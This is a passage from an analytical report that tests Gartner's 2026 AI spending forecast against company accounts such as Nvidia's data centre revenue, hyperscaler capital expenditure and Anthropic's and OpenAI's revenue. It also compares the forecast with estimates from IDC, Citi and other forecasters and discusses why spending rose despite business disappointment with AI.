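Gartner breaks down its total by product, not by buyer, so any division by buyer has to start from who usually buys each product. The table below does this for 2026, in billions of dollars. Most of the figures come from the November edition, as printed by IT之家. The figure for rented capacity is from August, and the one for phones and PCs is from September 2025, the latest Gartner has published. The figure for chips and network equipment is what remains of AI infrastructure after subtracting the other parts.

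| Likely buyers | Products | 2026 ($bn) | Share of total |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hyperscalers, neoclouds, some businesses and governments | AI-optimised servers | 528 | 19% |
| Server makers, device makers and cloud companies | AI chips and network equipment | about 455 | 17% |
| Consumers and businesses | Phones and PCs | about 538 | 20% |
| AI developers and businesses | Rented AI capacity | 42 | 2% |
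| Businesses, governments and some consumers | Services, software, models and everything else | 1,182 | 43% |

The old device figure is the least reliable number here. If Gartner now expects $600 billion of spending on AI phones and PCs, then spending on chips and network equipment comes to only $393 billion.

In May, Gartner quoted Lovelock as saying that AI spending so far had "primarily been driven by technology companies and hyperscalers". The table doesn't support this claim. Infrastructure is more than half of Gartner's total, but it includes phones and PCs, and without them its share falls to 37%. Technology companies also buy software and services, which could bring their share above half, but Gartner hasn't published how much they buy.

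Lovelock's statement makes more sense if it covers only spending that wouldn't have happened without AI, which excludes most phones and PCs, and probably much of the $1,034 billion that Gartner expects buyers to spend on AI software and services. Businesses may therefore be the largest group of buyers in Gartner's total even though, as Lovelock said in May, they "have yet to really flex their spending potential".

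Figures from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, help to separate hyperscalers from other server buyers. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, it sold $60.1 billion of data centre products to hyperscalers and $47.5 billion to a group it calls AI clouds, industrial and enterprise, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Hyperscalers therefore bought 56% of the total, and the growth rates in the filing imply that they bought about 69% a year earlier. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers rose by roughly 70% over the year, while its sales to the other group almost tripled.

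If hyperscalers also buy 56% of all AI-optimised servers, they will spend about $295 billion on them in 2026, or 11% of Gartner's total. Their share of servers is probably higher, because Google and Amazon also run servers built around chips of their own design, which Nvidia's sales don't include. At 70%, they would spend $369 billion, or 13% of the total. Hyperscalers also buy chips and network equipment directly, which adds to their share of the total, but they still account for a fairly small part of the $2.75 trillion, even though they are at the centre of most news about AI spending.

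Consumers may account for more. If they bought all the phones and half the PCs, they would spend about $465 billion, or 17% of the total, not counting chatbot subscriptions. The half is an assumption, since Gartner doesn't publish how many AI PCs go to households.

Government spending is the hardest to identify. Software Strategies Blog reports that Gartner named "sovereign AI programs", state-backed efforts to build domestic computing capacity, among the groups growing faster than it had expected. Gartner's public releases give no dollar amount for them. A national AI supercomputer would count as server spending, while a tax office's subscription to an AI assistant would count as software. Nvidia doesn't separate governments in its two groups either, so their share of the total could be 2% or 10%.

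### What capital expenditure shows about servers

Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) lists the four largest hyperscalers' planned capital expenditure for 2026. Amazon plans about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is about $740 billion if Alphabet and Meta spend their maximums. Gartner's $528 billion for AI-optimised servers is 71% of that total.

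The four companies probably don't spend 71% of their capital expenditure on AI servers, because they also have to pay for land, buildings, power supplies, cooling, network equipment and ordinary servers. Amazon's figure also includes warehouses and delivery equipment for its retail business. Many AI servers go to other buyers, as Nvidia's sales show. If hyperscalers buy between 56% and 70% of Gartner's server line, and these four make nearly all of those purchases, AI servers take up 40% to 50% of their capital expenditure. That would leave 50% to 60% for everything else, which is plausible.

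Amazon, Alphabet and Meta plan by calendar year, as Gartner does, but Microsoft's financial year runs from July to June. Its spending in calendar 2026 therefore falls into two financial years, and a report that confuses them can be off by many billions of dollars. That may be why Software Strategies Blog gave Microsoft's plan as $175 billion to $190 billion. Even the top of that range would raise the four-company total by less than 3%.

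This is a loose test, because a server line of $400 billion would also fit within $740 billion, and so would one of $650 billion, given how much other buyers spend. Comparing growth rates is a little more informative. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), so their plans for 2026 imply growth of about 80%. Gartner forecasts growth of about 83% in its server line.

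### What Nvidia's sales show about servers

Nvidia's revenue is a better test because it gives an approximate minimum for spending on AI servers. Buyers pay for the rest of the server as well as the Nvidia chips, so total spending on AI servers should be well above what Nvidia earns from the parts that go into them.

Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its fiscal 2027 covers most of calendar 2026. Nvidia (2026) reported data centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter to 26 July, and the company reported $107.6 billion for the next. The other two quarters in the table are estimates.

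| Quarter of fiscal 2027 | End of quarter | Data centre revenue ($bn) |
|---|---|---:|
| First | 26 April 2026 | about 75 |
| Second | 26 July 2026 | 89.0 |
| Third | 25 October 2026 | 107.6 |
| Fourth | 31 January 2027 | about 121 |
| **Year** | | **about 393** |

The first-quarter estimate uses Nvidia's statement that its total revenue rose 18% in the second quarter, and assumes that data centres made up the same share of revenue in both quarters. The fourth-quarter estimate uses Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion in revenue, give or take 3%, and again assumes a steady share. That quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Removing January 2027 and adding the first weeks of January 2026 brings the calendar-year figure to about $370 billion.

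That is 70% of Gartner's $528 billion. The remaining $158 billion has to cover the memory, storage, power supplies and casing in servers with Nvidia chips, plus the server makers' profit. It also has to cover every AI server built around chips from other companies, including Google, Amazon, AMD and Chinese suppliers. Nvidia assumed in its latest forecast that it would sell no data centre processors in China, so Gartner's worldwide figure must include Chinese servers that Nvidia's revenue doesn't.

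The remainder is larger than $158 billion for two reasons. First, some of Nvidia's data centre revenue comes from network equipment, which Gartner counts separately. If network equipment made up a sixth of that revenue, the remainder would be about $220 billion. Second, Nvidia sells its chips before the finished servers are sold. With sales growing this fast, a two-month delay would lower the comparable Nvidia figure to roughly $335 billion.

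The company accounts suggest that Gartner's server figure is about the right size, but they can't confirm it to within $50 billion. If the figure is wrong, it is more likely to be too low than too high, because subtracting Nvidia's sales leaves a fairly small amount for everything else it has to cover. An error on the low side would also fit Gartner's record on data centres.

Gartner's forecast that spending on AI-optimised servers will reach $957 billion in 2027 is much harder to support. To stay at 70% of that spending, Nvidia's data centre revenue would have to reach about $670 billion that year, roughly 50% more than its expected pace at the end of 2026. Nvidia is preparing for strong growth, and its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. But those are promises to buy from suppliers, and customers still have to order the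 finished products.

### What do OpenAI and Anthropic earn?

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. The November edition of Gartner's forecast puts 2026 spending across all suppliers at $28 billion for generative AI models and $30 billion for agents and assistants.

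The two sets of figures measure different things. Annualised revenue, also called run-rate revenue, is a company's current revenue expressed as a yearly rate. Companies typically calculate it by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12 (Willison, 2026). If a company earns $1 billion in January and its monthly revenue then rises by $500 million every month, it earns $6.5 billion in December. Its annualised revenue is then $78 billion, although it earned only $45 billion over the year. For a company growing this quickly, annualised revenue is a better indication of next year's revenue than of this year's.

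Todd's figure is well supported by other revenue estimates. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research company Sacra, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion in July. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's was more than $40 billion, but warned that the two companies may calculate it differently.

Actual revenue gives a firmer check. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) cites the company's amended filing to sell shares to the public, which reported revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second. OpenAI hasn't published accounts, but it told investors that its revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. At that rate, the two companies together would bring in about $108 billion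 a year.

Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown since then. Sacra estimates that it reached $80 billion at the end of October. Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic left its own figure for that date blank in the filing. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

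The fair comparison with Gartner uses revenue that the companies have already earned. All the amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Measure | Period | Amount ($bn) |
|---|---|---:|
| Gartner: generative AI models, all suppliers | All of 2026 | 28 |
| Gartner: AI agents and assistants, all suppliers | All of 2026 | 30 |
| Anthropic: revenue | January to September 2026 | 33.2 |
| Anthropic: usage fees only | January to September 2026 | 26.3 |
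| OpenAI: revenue | April to September 2026 | about 17 |

Anthropic earned more in the first nine months of 2026 than Gartner expects to be spent worldwide on generative AI models in the full year. If Anthropic and OpenAI each earn as much in the fourth quarter as they did in the third, their combined revenue for 2026 will be about $77 billion, excluding OpenAI's first quarter. The two lines in Gartner's forecast total $58 billion, which includes spending on Google and every other supplier.

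Resale could make the comparison slightly less accurate. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models. If a customer pays Amazon $100 to use Claude and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic could record either $100 or $80 as revenue, depending on its accounting method. Gartner's figure is meant to count the full $100 that the customer spends. But even with a fifth of all its revenue removed, Anthropic would have had $26.6 billion in revenue by the end of September.

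### Can classification account for the gap?

Gartner could be counting much of this money in other categories. Chatbot subscriptions are the easiest to reclassify, since they fit better under assistants than under models. But subscriptions brought in only $6.9 billion of Anthropic's $33.2 billion, according to Sacra. The rest was usage fees, which depend on how much customers use the models. If those fees keep their share of revenue and the fourth quarter matches the third, they will reach nearly $40 billion for the year, still well above Gartner's worldwide figure for models.

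Another possibility is that Gartner leaves out what software companies pay for models they build into their own products. In July, Gartner described its figures for models and platforms as "end-user spending". A company that sells a coding tool built on Claude may not count as an end user. Gartner would then record only what the tool's customers pay, probably under AI software.

Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months. If all five were software companies of this kind and paid only usage fees, removing them would leave about $28 billion of usage fees for the year. That equals Gartner's entire models line, with nothing left for OpenAI, Google or anyone else. Gartner would have to be leaving out, or counting elsewhere, far more than five customers.

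Classification could account for the size of the gap. Some businesses reach the models through a cloud company's platform, and Gartner has separate lines for AI platforms, worth about $36 billion in 2026. Its lines for software and services are easily large enough to contain all of the missing money. The Next Platform guessed that usage fees were in services. Gartner hasn't published enough to rule out any of these possibilities.

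Growth is harder to account for. Gartner expected worldwide spending on models to rise by about $15 billion in 2026, from $13.0 billion to $28.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025, according to Rijo, so by September it had already risen by nearly $29 billion. For Gartner's figure to be right, most of that new revenue would have to fall outside the models category, even though Anthropic sells models.

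An out-of-date forecast seems a more likely explanation for at least part of the gap. Gartner builds its figures for past years from vendors' sales, and Anthropic didn't publish any accounts until 26 October. Gartner's July release came out less than three weeks after the end of a quarter in which Anthropic's revenue more than doubled. Gartner had by then cut its 2026 forecast for models, perhaps because it had moved some products to other categories. But its November edition came out after Anthropic published its accounts and still forecast $28 billion.

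The accounts therefore contradict the models line if a reader takes it as the revenue of companies that develop AI models. They don't show whether Gartner's total is too low, because Gartner may have counted the money in another category. Even if Gartner had missed both companies completely, adding $77 billion would raise the total by less than 3%.

Anthropic's revenue also supports Lovelock's claim that inference was growing faster than expected, although Gartner's figures for AI models hardly reflected that growth. Anthropic's sales rose 47% in the third quarter even though, as Nolan reported, lower prices and discounts reduced them by about $600 million, so customers must have been using its models much more.

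Businesses are paying for most of that use. Over the past year, 74% of Anthropic's revenue came from more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000. Some are technology companies, so this doesn't prove that ordinary businesses have started to spend heavily, but a group that large probably includes other kinds of companies too.

### Rented capacity

In August, Gartner forecast that spending on AI-optimised IaaS, which excludes hyperscalers' use of their own servers, would rise from $21.5 billion in 2025 to $42.3 billion in 2026 and $66.1 billion in 2027.

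The accounts of the large cloud companies are a poor test of this figure because Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet report cloud sales that combine rented AI capacity with storage, databases and ordinary servers. A large customer's accounts are more useful, because the rent it pays is revenue for the company that owns the machines.

Sacra reports that Anthropic, one such customer, had compute and infrastructure expenses of $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total would be about $28.7 billion, or 68% of Gartner's worldwide figure for AI-optimised IaaS. That would leave less than $14 billion for all other customers, including OpenAI, which also rents most of its computing capacity.

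Much of Anthropic's expense is clearly rent, though perhaps not all of it. Rijo reported that the company attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to two costs, one of which was $5.0 billion for computing capacity under short-term commitments. Anthropic had taken this capacity at short notice and at much higher prices than under its long contracts. One customer therefore spent 12% of Gartner's worldwide figure for the year on short-term capacity in a single quarter.

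Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a commentary by an investor in Anthropic, describes Anthropic's agreement to pay xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. The figure came from a filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI. A full year at that rate would cost $15 billion, more than a third of Gartner's figure. Anthropic's reported expense probably already includes these payments, so they shouldn't be added to it.

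The mismatch seems likely to grow. According to Sacra, Anthropic has promised to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, and almost all of its commitments are for computing and infrastructure. Gartner's worldwide forecast for 2027 is $66.1 billion. Some of Anthropic's payments will be for dedicated infrastructure that Gartner may not count as IaaS, but one company's bills should be far below a forecast for the worldwide market.

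Gartner may be measuring something narrower. Lovelock told The Next Platform in 2025 that the line contained revenue that hyperscalers book. If he meant this literally, the line leaves out what customers pay neoclouds and xAI. Gartner might also treat a ten-year contract for a dedicated data centre as a different product from GPUs that a bank rents by the hour. Or it could be counting some of Anthropic's payments in the other $245 billion it expects to be spent on rented infrastructure in 2026.

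None of these explanations fits the August release very well. Gartner attributed the growth partly to training large language models, and put spending on training at $19 billion in 2026. Only a few companies, including Anthropic, train the largest models. It would be odd for Gartner to name their work as a reason for the growth if it had left out their biggest contracts.

Gartner's $42 billion figure is almost certainly too low if it is meant to cover everything customers pay for rented AI capacity. Gartner may have a narrower market in mind, but it hasn't published which contracts it includes, so we can't tell from company accounts whether the figure is right for that market. An error would matter a lot to anyone using the figure to judge the neoclouds' market, but doubling the figure would add less than 2% to Gartner's total.

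## Why do other estimates of AI spending differ so much from Gartner's?

Other estimates differ from Gartner's mainly because they count different things. Gartner's figure for AI infrastructure in 2026 is about three times the figure from its competitor IDC, but more than 90% of that gap comes from phones, PCs, chips and other products that IDC doesn't count. Some other well-known figures measure investment in AI companies, or payments that companies have promised to make over many years, rather than sales. The forecasters agree that spending will keep rising fast, but they all rely heavily on the plans of the same few companies.

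### The main estimates

International Data Corporation (IDC) sells much the same kind of research as Gartner. In April, IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Caps Historic Year at ~$90 Billion in Q4 2025* (2026) forecast that worldwide spending on AI infrastructure would reach $487 billion in 2026. In July, IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) raised that to $497 billion. IDC's *Agentic AI to Dominate IT Budget Expansion Over Next Five Years* (2025) gave a broader forecast, which includes software and services, of $1.3 trillion in AI spending in 2029.

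Stanford University's annual AI Index put 2025 corporate investment in AI at $581 billion, according to Digital Applied's *AI Spending in 2026* (2026). Software Strategies Blog collected estimates of data centre investment from the research firm Dell'Oro, the consultancy McKinsey and the banks Citi, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Bloomberg added up what five technology companies have promised to spend, as The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026).

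| Publisher | Amount ($bn) | Period | What it counts | Whose money | Forecast or result |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner's total | 2,746 | 2026 | AI hardware, software and services, including phones and PCs | Businesses, governments and consumers | Forecast |
| IDC, all AI | 1,300 | 2029 | AI infrastructure, software and services | Businesses and service providers | Forecast |
| IDC, infrastructure | 497 | 2026 | Servers and storage that run AI | Mostly cloud and internet companies | Forecast |
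| IDC, infrastructure | 318 | 2025 | Servers and storage that run AI | Mostly cloud and internet companies | Result |
| Stanford | 581 | 2025 | Corporate investment in AI | Investors and companies making acquisitions | Result |
| Dell'Oro | nearly 1,000 | 2026 | Data centre equipment and facilities, for AI or not | All data centre owners | Forecast |
| Citi | 1,000 | 2026 | AI-related capital expenditure | All spenders | Forecast |
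| Goldman Sachs | about 800 | 2026 | All capital expenditure, for AI or not | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle | Forecast |
| Morgan Stanley | 2,900 | 2025 to 2028 | Data centre capital expenditure | Hyperscalers, lenders and other investors | Forecast |
| McKinsey | 6,700 | To 2030 | Data centres of all kinds, including chips, buildings and power | All data centre owners | Forecast |
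| Bloomberg | more than 3,000 | Up to 30 years | Promised spending on data centres, equipment, energy and leases, plus some unrelated items | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle | Count of commitments |

### Purchases and investment

Gartner counts purchases of AI products, while Stanford's AI Index counts money that goes into AI companies. Earlier editions of the index defined corporate investment as private funding rounds, acquisitions, minority stakes and share offerings. If a software company buys an AI start-up for $5 billion, Stanford's figure rises by $5 billion but Gartner's doesn't change, because it excludes investment. Spending the same amount on AI servers would raise only Gartner's total.

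The $581 billion is therefore not a low estimate of Gartner's total, and adding it to that total would count some dollars twice. AI developers spend much of the money they raise on computing capacity, so the same dollars would be counted when investors provide them and again when developers spend them. Digital Applied also warns against combining the figures from Gartner, Stanford and IDC, which it says people often blend into one story.

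### Annual spending and long commitments

Bloomberg's $3 trillion estimate covers only five companies, but it is larger than Gartner's total for 2026 because it includes payments due many years from now.

Suppose a hyperscaler signs a 15-year lease on a data centre for $2 billion a year. Its commitments rise by $30 billion immediately, but it pays that money over 15 years. Gartner's total almost certainly leaves out even the annual payments, because it excludes buildings.

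Spread evenly, $3 trillion would come to $300 billion a year over ten years, or $100 billion a year over 30. The real payments are probably uneven, because companies pay for equipment soon after ordering it and pay rent over the length of a lease.

Companies also report their backlog, which is what customers have contracted to pay them for work not yet delivered. Oracle's backlog was $664 billion after its latest first quarter, and Citi put the hyperscalers' combined backlog at about $1.7 trillion in mid-2026, according to Software Strategies Blog. Backlog is future income for the cloud companies, whereas Bloomberg counted their future costs. If Oracle leases a building to serve a customer, the customer's contract adds to Oracle's backlog and the rent adds to its commitments, so adding the two together would count part of the same project twice.

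Forecasts that cover several years cause a similar problem. In March, Citi estimated AI capital expenditure at $8.9 trillion for 2026 to 2030, an average of nearly $1.8 trillion a year. But it expects spending of only $1 trillion in 2026, rising to $3.8 trillion in 2030, so the average is a poor guide to any one year.

Some of these long forecasts are also out of date. Morgan Stanley's $2.9 trillion covers 2025 to 2028, but the bank has also put AI capital expenditure at a little under $1 trillion for 2026 alone. That would leave about $2 trillion for the other three years, which seems too little if spending keeps rising. McKinsey's $6.7 trillion estimate, which includes $5.2 trillion for AI data centres, was published in April 2025. Software Strategies Blog added up Gartner's latest annual forecasts for data centre systems and got $8.07 trillion for 2026 to 2030. That total is higher than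 McKinsey's even though it leaves out the buildings and power that McKinsey included.

### Hardware, software and services

Dell'Oro and Goldman Sachs count some things that Gartner leaves out, such as buildings and servers for ordinary computing, but exclude others that it counts, such as consulting fees, software subscriptions and phones. Large amounts on both sides offset each other, so the difference between $1 trillion and $2.75 trillion doesn't measure how much businesses and consumers spend on AI software and services.

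IDC's broader forecast is the closest in scope to Gartner's total, but it is much smaller. IDC expected AI spending to grow by 31.9% a year from 2025 to 2029, which implies about $430 billion in 2025 and $570 billion in 2026. A month later, Gartner put its total for 2025 at $1,479 billion.

Phones, PCs and double-counted chips can't explain that whole gap. In Gartner's September 2025 table, software, services and models alone total $595 billion for 2025, which is $165 billion more than IDC's total including hardware. Gartner appears to count the full price of software with AI features, while IDC may count only part of it. This is a guess, because IDC's release doesn't define the software and services it includes.

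IDC's broader forecast of $1.3 trillion in 2029 also looks too low compared with its newer forecast of $1.08 trillion for AI infrastructure alone that year. If the broader forecast included all of that infrastructure spending, only $220 billion would be left for AI software and services worldwide.

IDC's AI and Generative AI Spending Guide breaks spending down by industry and region. *European AI Spending to Reach $290 Billion by 2029* (La Croce, 2026) uses that guide to forecast European spending, which would be about 22% of IDC's $1.3 trillion for the world. Western Europe bought less than 6% of AI infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026, while the United States bought 76%. The dates and regions don't match exactly, but Europe clearly looks like a much larger AI market when estimates include software and services.

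### From Gartner's infrastructure figure to IDC's

Gartner's November edition puts AI infrastructure spending at $1,563 billion in 2026. IDC's latest forecast is $497 billion, which is $1,066 billion lower.

IDC counts spending on servers and storage systems that run AI software. *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Reach $758Bn USD Mark by 2029* (IDC, 2025) explains that this includes machines for developing models, running them, and running ordinary applications with some AI functions. Servers made up 97.6% of the spending in the first quarter of 2026, and storage made up the rest. IDC counts the chips as part of the finished server and doesn't count network equipment separately.

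The table below starts with Gartner's figure, removes what IDC leaves out and adds what only IDC includes. All amounts are for 2026.

| Step | Amount ($bn) |
|---|---:|
| Gartner's AI infrastructure | 1,563 |
| Remove phones and PCs | −538 |
| Remove chips and network equipment sold separately | −455 |
| Remove rented AI capacity | −42 |
| **Gartner's AI-optimised servers** | **528** |
| Add servers that run AI without special AI chips | about +40 |
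| Add storage for AI | about +12 |
| **Gartner's figures adjusted to IDC's definition** | **about 580** |
| IDC's forecast | 497 |
| **Unexplained difference** | **about 83** |

The split between devices and chips is a rough estimate, but it doesn't affect the result, because Gartner published the server figure directly.

The $40 billion adjustment is less certain. IDC reported that servers with built-in AI chips accounted for 91.8% of AI server spending in the second quarter of 2025. The other 8.2% went to servers that run AI on ordinary processors. Gartner's category excludes those servers, and 8.2% of IDC's 2026 forecast would be about $40 billion. But IDC's July figures seem to class all AI servers as having AI chips. If that is right, the adjustment is unnecessary and the unexplained difference falls to $43 billion.

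So between $43 billion and $83 billion remains unexplained, or 4% to 8% of the original difference.

Most of the remainder probably comes from different views of how fast sales are growing. The two firms' figures for 2025 are close. IDC's shares for servers and for machines with AI chips imply that about $285 billion of its $318 billion for that year went to the kind of server Gartner counts, while Gartner's January release implied about $288 billion. For 2026, Gartner expects growth of about 83% and IDC expects 56%, a difference of roughly $80 billion.

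Gartner also had nearly four more months of information than IDC. IDC published its forecast in July, while Gartner published in November, after a very strong second quarter for server sales.

Resellers' margins could explain a little of the difference if Gartner counts what buyers pay and IDC counts what manufacturers receive. Contract manufacturers that sell directly to buyers accounted for 54% of server sales in the second quarter. A 10% margin on the other 46% of IDC's AI servers would come to only about $22 billion.

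Gartner's server forecasts aren't always higher than IDC's. In January, Gartner forecast about $430 billion of spending on AI-optimised servers in 2026, less than IDC forecast three months later. Software Strategies Blog reports that Gartner's client forecast of 24 July put AI infrastructure spending in 2030 at $2.79 trillion, including $904 billion for devices, $656 billion for AI chips and $982 billion for AI-optimised servers. Three days earlier, IDC had forecast $1.21 trillion for AI servers and storage in 2030, $228 billion more than Gartner's server figure. A fixed difference in definitions probably wouldn't make Gartner's figure lower in some comparisons and higher in others.

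### Do the forecasters agree about growth?

These forecasters all expect spending to rise a great deal by 2030, but their growth rates range from 16% to 40% a year. The table below gives annual figures in billions of dollars. The growth rates are calculated from the two amounts in each row.

| Forecast | 2026 | 2030 | Average growth a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Citi: AI capital expenditure | 1,000 | 3,800 | 40% |
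| Dell'Oro: all data centres | nearly 1,000 | more than 3,000 | about 32% |
| Gartner: data centre systems | 879 | 2,158 | 25% |
| IDC: AI infrastructure | 497 | 1,210 | 25% |
| Gartner's total, July client forecast | 2,670 | 5,950 | 22% |
| Goldman Sachs: AI capital expenditure | 765 | 1,600 (in 2031) | 16% |

Dell'Oro's 2026 figure comes from February and its 2030 figure from August. If Dell'Oro has since raised its 2026 figure too, its growth rate should be lower. The Goldman Sachs row is a scenario based on stated assumptions, and the bank says it is not a forecast.

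The two broad forecasts of AI spending, from Gartner and IDC, also agree more closely on growth than on size. According to Software Strategies Blog, the client version of Gartner's January forecast put spending at $4.71 trillion in 2029, more than three times IDC's $1.3 trillion. But Gartner's figures implied growth of 28% a year from 2025, fairly close to the 32% that IDC expected.

Several forecasters expect growth to slow sharply towards the end of the decade. Gartner forecasts that spending on data centre systems will grow by less than 9% in 2030, and IDC's figures imply that spending on AI infrastructure will grow by 12% that year. Goldman Sachs expects the capital expenditure of the five companies in its estimate to grow by half in 2027, to $1.2 trillion, and by only about 17% in 2028.

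Earlier predictions of a slowdown, by Gartner and others, have proved wrong. In October 2025, IDC said it had dropped its assumption that American demand for AI servers would slow in late 2025 and early 2026. According to Software Strategies Blog, Goldman Sachs found that at the start of both 2024 and 2025, Wall Street analysts expected hyperscalers' capital expenditure to grow by about 20% that year. It grew by more than 50% in both years.

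The forecasters have all since raised their figures. IDC increased its forecast for 2029 by 42% in nine months, from $758 billion to $1.08 trillion. Dell'Oro raised its 2030 forecast from $1.7 trillion to more than $3 trillion in about six months. Gartner raised its 2030 forecast for data centre systems by 58% in one quarter.

This agreement would be stronger evidence if the forecasters had reached it independently. Dell'Oro's research head attributed its increase partly to hyperscalers' higher spending plans, and IDC calls those plans the most reliable early sign of demand for AI infrastructure. Gartner also assumed in its September 2025 edition that the major hyperscalers would invest more. If a few large companies cut their plans, most of these forecasts would probably fall together.

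Sales so far in 2026 are a better test of the near-term forecasts. IDC put spending on AI servers at $87.6 billion in the first quarter. For the second quarter, *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) reported sales of $87.4 billion for servers with GPUs and $27.5 billion for servers with other accelerator chips, a total of $114.9 billion. Quarterly sales would have to grow by about 15% in both the third and fourth quarters to reach IDC's forecast for the year, and by about 25% to reach Gartner's $528 billion. Nvidia's data centre revenue rose by 21% between its second and third fiscal quarters, so the final figure could easily fall between the two forecasts.

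Much of this growth comes from higher prices. Stolarski and colleagues found that dollar sales of GPU servers rose 28% over the year to the second quarter, while the number sold fell 11%. The average price rose 44%, to about $170,200. Vendors mostly blamed expensive memory and component shortages. Newer servers may also have more computing power, so buyers didn't necessarily add less capacity than a year earlier.

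## Why did Gartner expect spending to rise while businesses were disappointed with AI?

Gartner expected spending to rise because much of it didn't depend on businesses being pleased with AI. Technology companies were building data centres for demand they expected later, and ordinary businesses were getting AI as a feature of software they already paid for. The evidence is strong for the first explanation and mixed for the second. Gartner's later figures don't support Lovelock's prediction that 2026 would be the "inflection year" for business spending. Despite the disappointment, AI did bring some gains. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 80% of people who used AI at work said it made them more productive, but only 37% of respondents said it had added anything to their company's earnings.

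### The hype cycle

The hype cycle is a curve that Gartner has used since 1995 to describe how expectations of a new technology rise and fall over five stages. An invention or early product attracts attention (the Innovation Trigger), and publicity then raises hopes beyond what the technology can do (the Peak of Inflated Expectations). Interest falls when early projects disappoint (the Trough of Disillusionment). Companies then gradually learn what the technology is good for (the Slope of Enlightenment), and its use eventually becomes routine (the Plateau of Productivity).

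The height of the curve represents expectations, not sales, so a technology can sell more every year while it slides into the trough. Suppose a company expects an AI assistant to handle half its customer calls, and it handles only a tenth. The managers are disappointed, but they may keep the assistant because it still saves more than the subscription costs.

In January Gartner put "AI" in the trough, while the September forecast, as Gibson reported it, named generative AI. The September version makes more sense, because banks have used older kinds of AI to detect fraud for decades, and those are hardly at the same stage as chatbots.

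The main criticism of the hype cycle is that most technologies don't follow it. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of more than 200 technologies, he found only a handful that Gartner had spotted early and that then moved even roughly along the curve. More than 50 appeared in only one year's chart.

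Gartner offers the curve as a guide to when a client should adopt a technology, not as a law. It marks some technologies as likely to become obsolete before they reach the plateau, and a technology that leaves the general chart may continue on a more specialised one. So a technology's disappearance from the chart doesn't always mean that a prediction failed. But a curve with so many exceptions can't show whether or when AI will leave its trough, so the spending forecast needs other support.

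### Building ahead of demand

Infrastructure spending can rise quickly while customers are disappointed because it depends on expected future demand. A cloud company ordering servers for a data centre that opens in 2027 cares about how much AI its customers will use in 2028. An insurer's decision to cancel a chatbot project in 2025 matters to that company only if it is a sign of later demand. Gartner had also noted in September 2025 that investment was spreading beyond the American technology giants to Chinese companies and new AI cloud providers.

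The forecasts published since January fit this explanation well, since about 90% of what Gartner had added to its 2026 total by November was for infrastructure. They don't show whether there will be enough demand to pay for the data centres.

But building ahead of demand explains only part of the 44% growth that Gartner forecast in January. Infrastructure made up only about half of the dollar increase, and some of that was phones and PCs, which people buy to use straight away. Most of the rest was AI software and services, and businesses buy most of those, so Gartner also had to explain why disappointed customers would spend more.

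### AI as a feature of existing software

Lovelock explained in Gartner's January release that businesses would most often get AI from "their incumbent software provider" rather than through "a new moonshot project".

An insurer, for example, could hire engineers and consultants to build a system that settles claims by itself. The insurer would need a business case, clean data and the board's approval, and the project might fail. Alternatively, the company that supplies its claims software could add a feature that summarises each claim, and raise the subscription by 10% at the next renewal. The insurer would probably pay, since changing supplier would cost more than the increase. Its spending on AI would then rise even if nobody there believed that AI would transform the business.

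In September Lovelock added that the risks of runaway costs and of depending on one supplier were "not deterring buyers". By then, according to Gibson, software suppliers had their own reason to add AI, as they feared losing customers to agents that work across several suppliers' programs.

A Gartner survey suggests that this modest approach also works better. In November and December 2025, Gartner (2026) asked 782 managers of IT infrastructure and operations about their AI projects. The managers blamed many of their failures on expecting too much, too fast, especially from systems meant to repair themselves. Among managers with at least one success, a third credited building AI into the systems and processes people already used.

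The best evidence against Lovelock's explanation comes from McKinsey's annual survey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that 32% of respondents worked for organisations that had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. A company that skipped one small program and renewed all its other subscriptions would count. But among the companies that reported the largest returns from AI, the share was nearly half. If more companies build their own software, some of the money they spend on software will move from suppliers to the developers of the models behind the coding tools.

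Michael Chui, who also co-wrote the survey, took a view closer to Lovelock's. He wrote that companies increasingly treat tools such as chatbots as a necessary cost of doing business, like office software. Companies usually renew their email service without checking whether it earned a return the year before.

### Was 2026 the inflection year?

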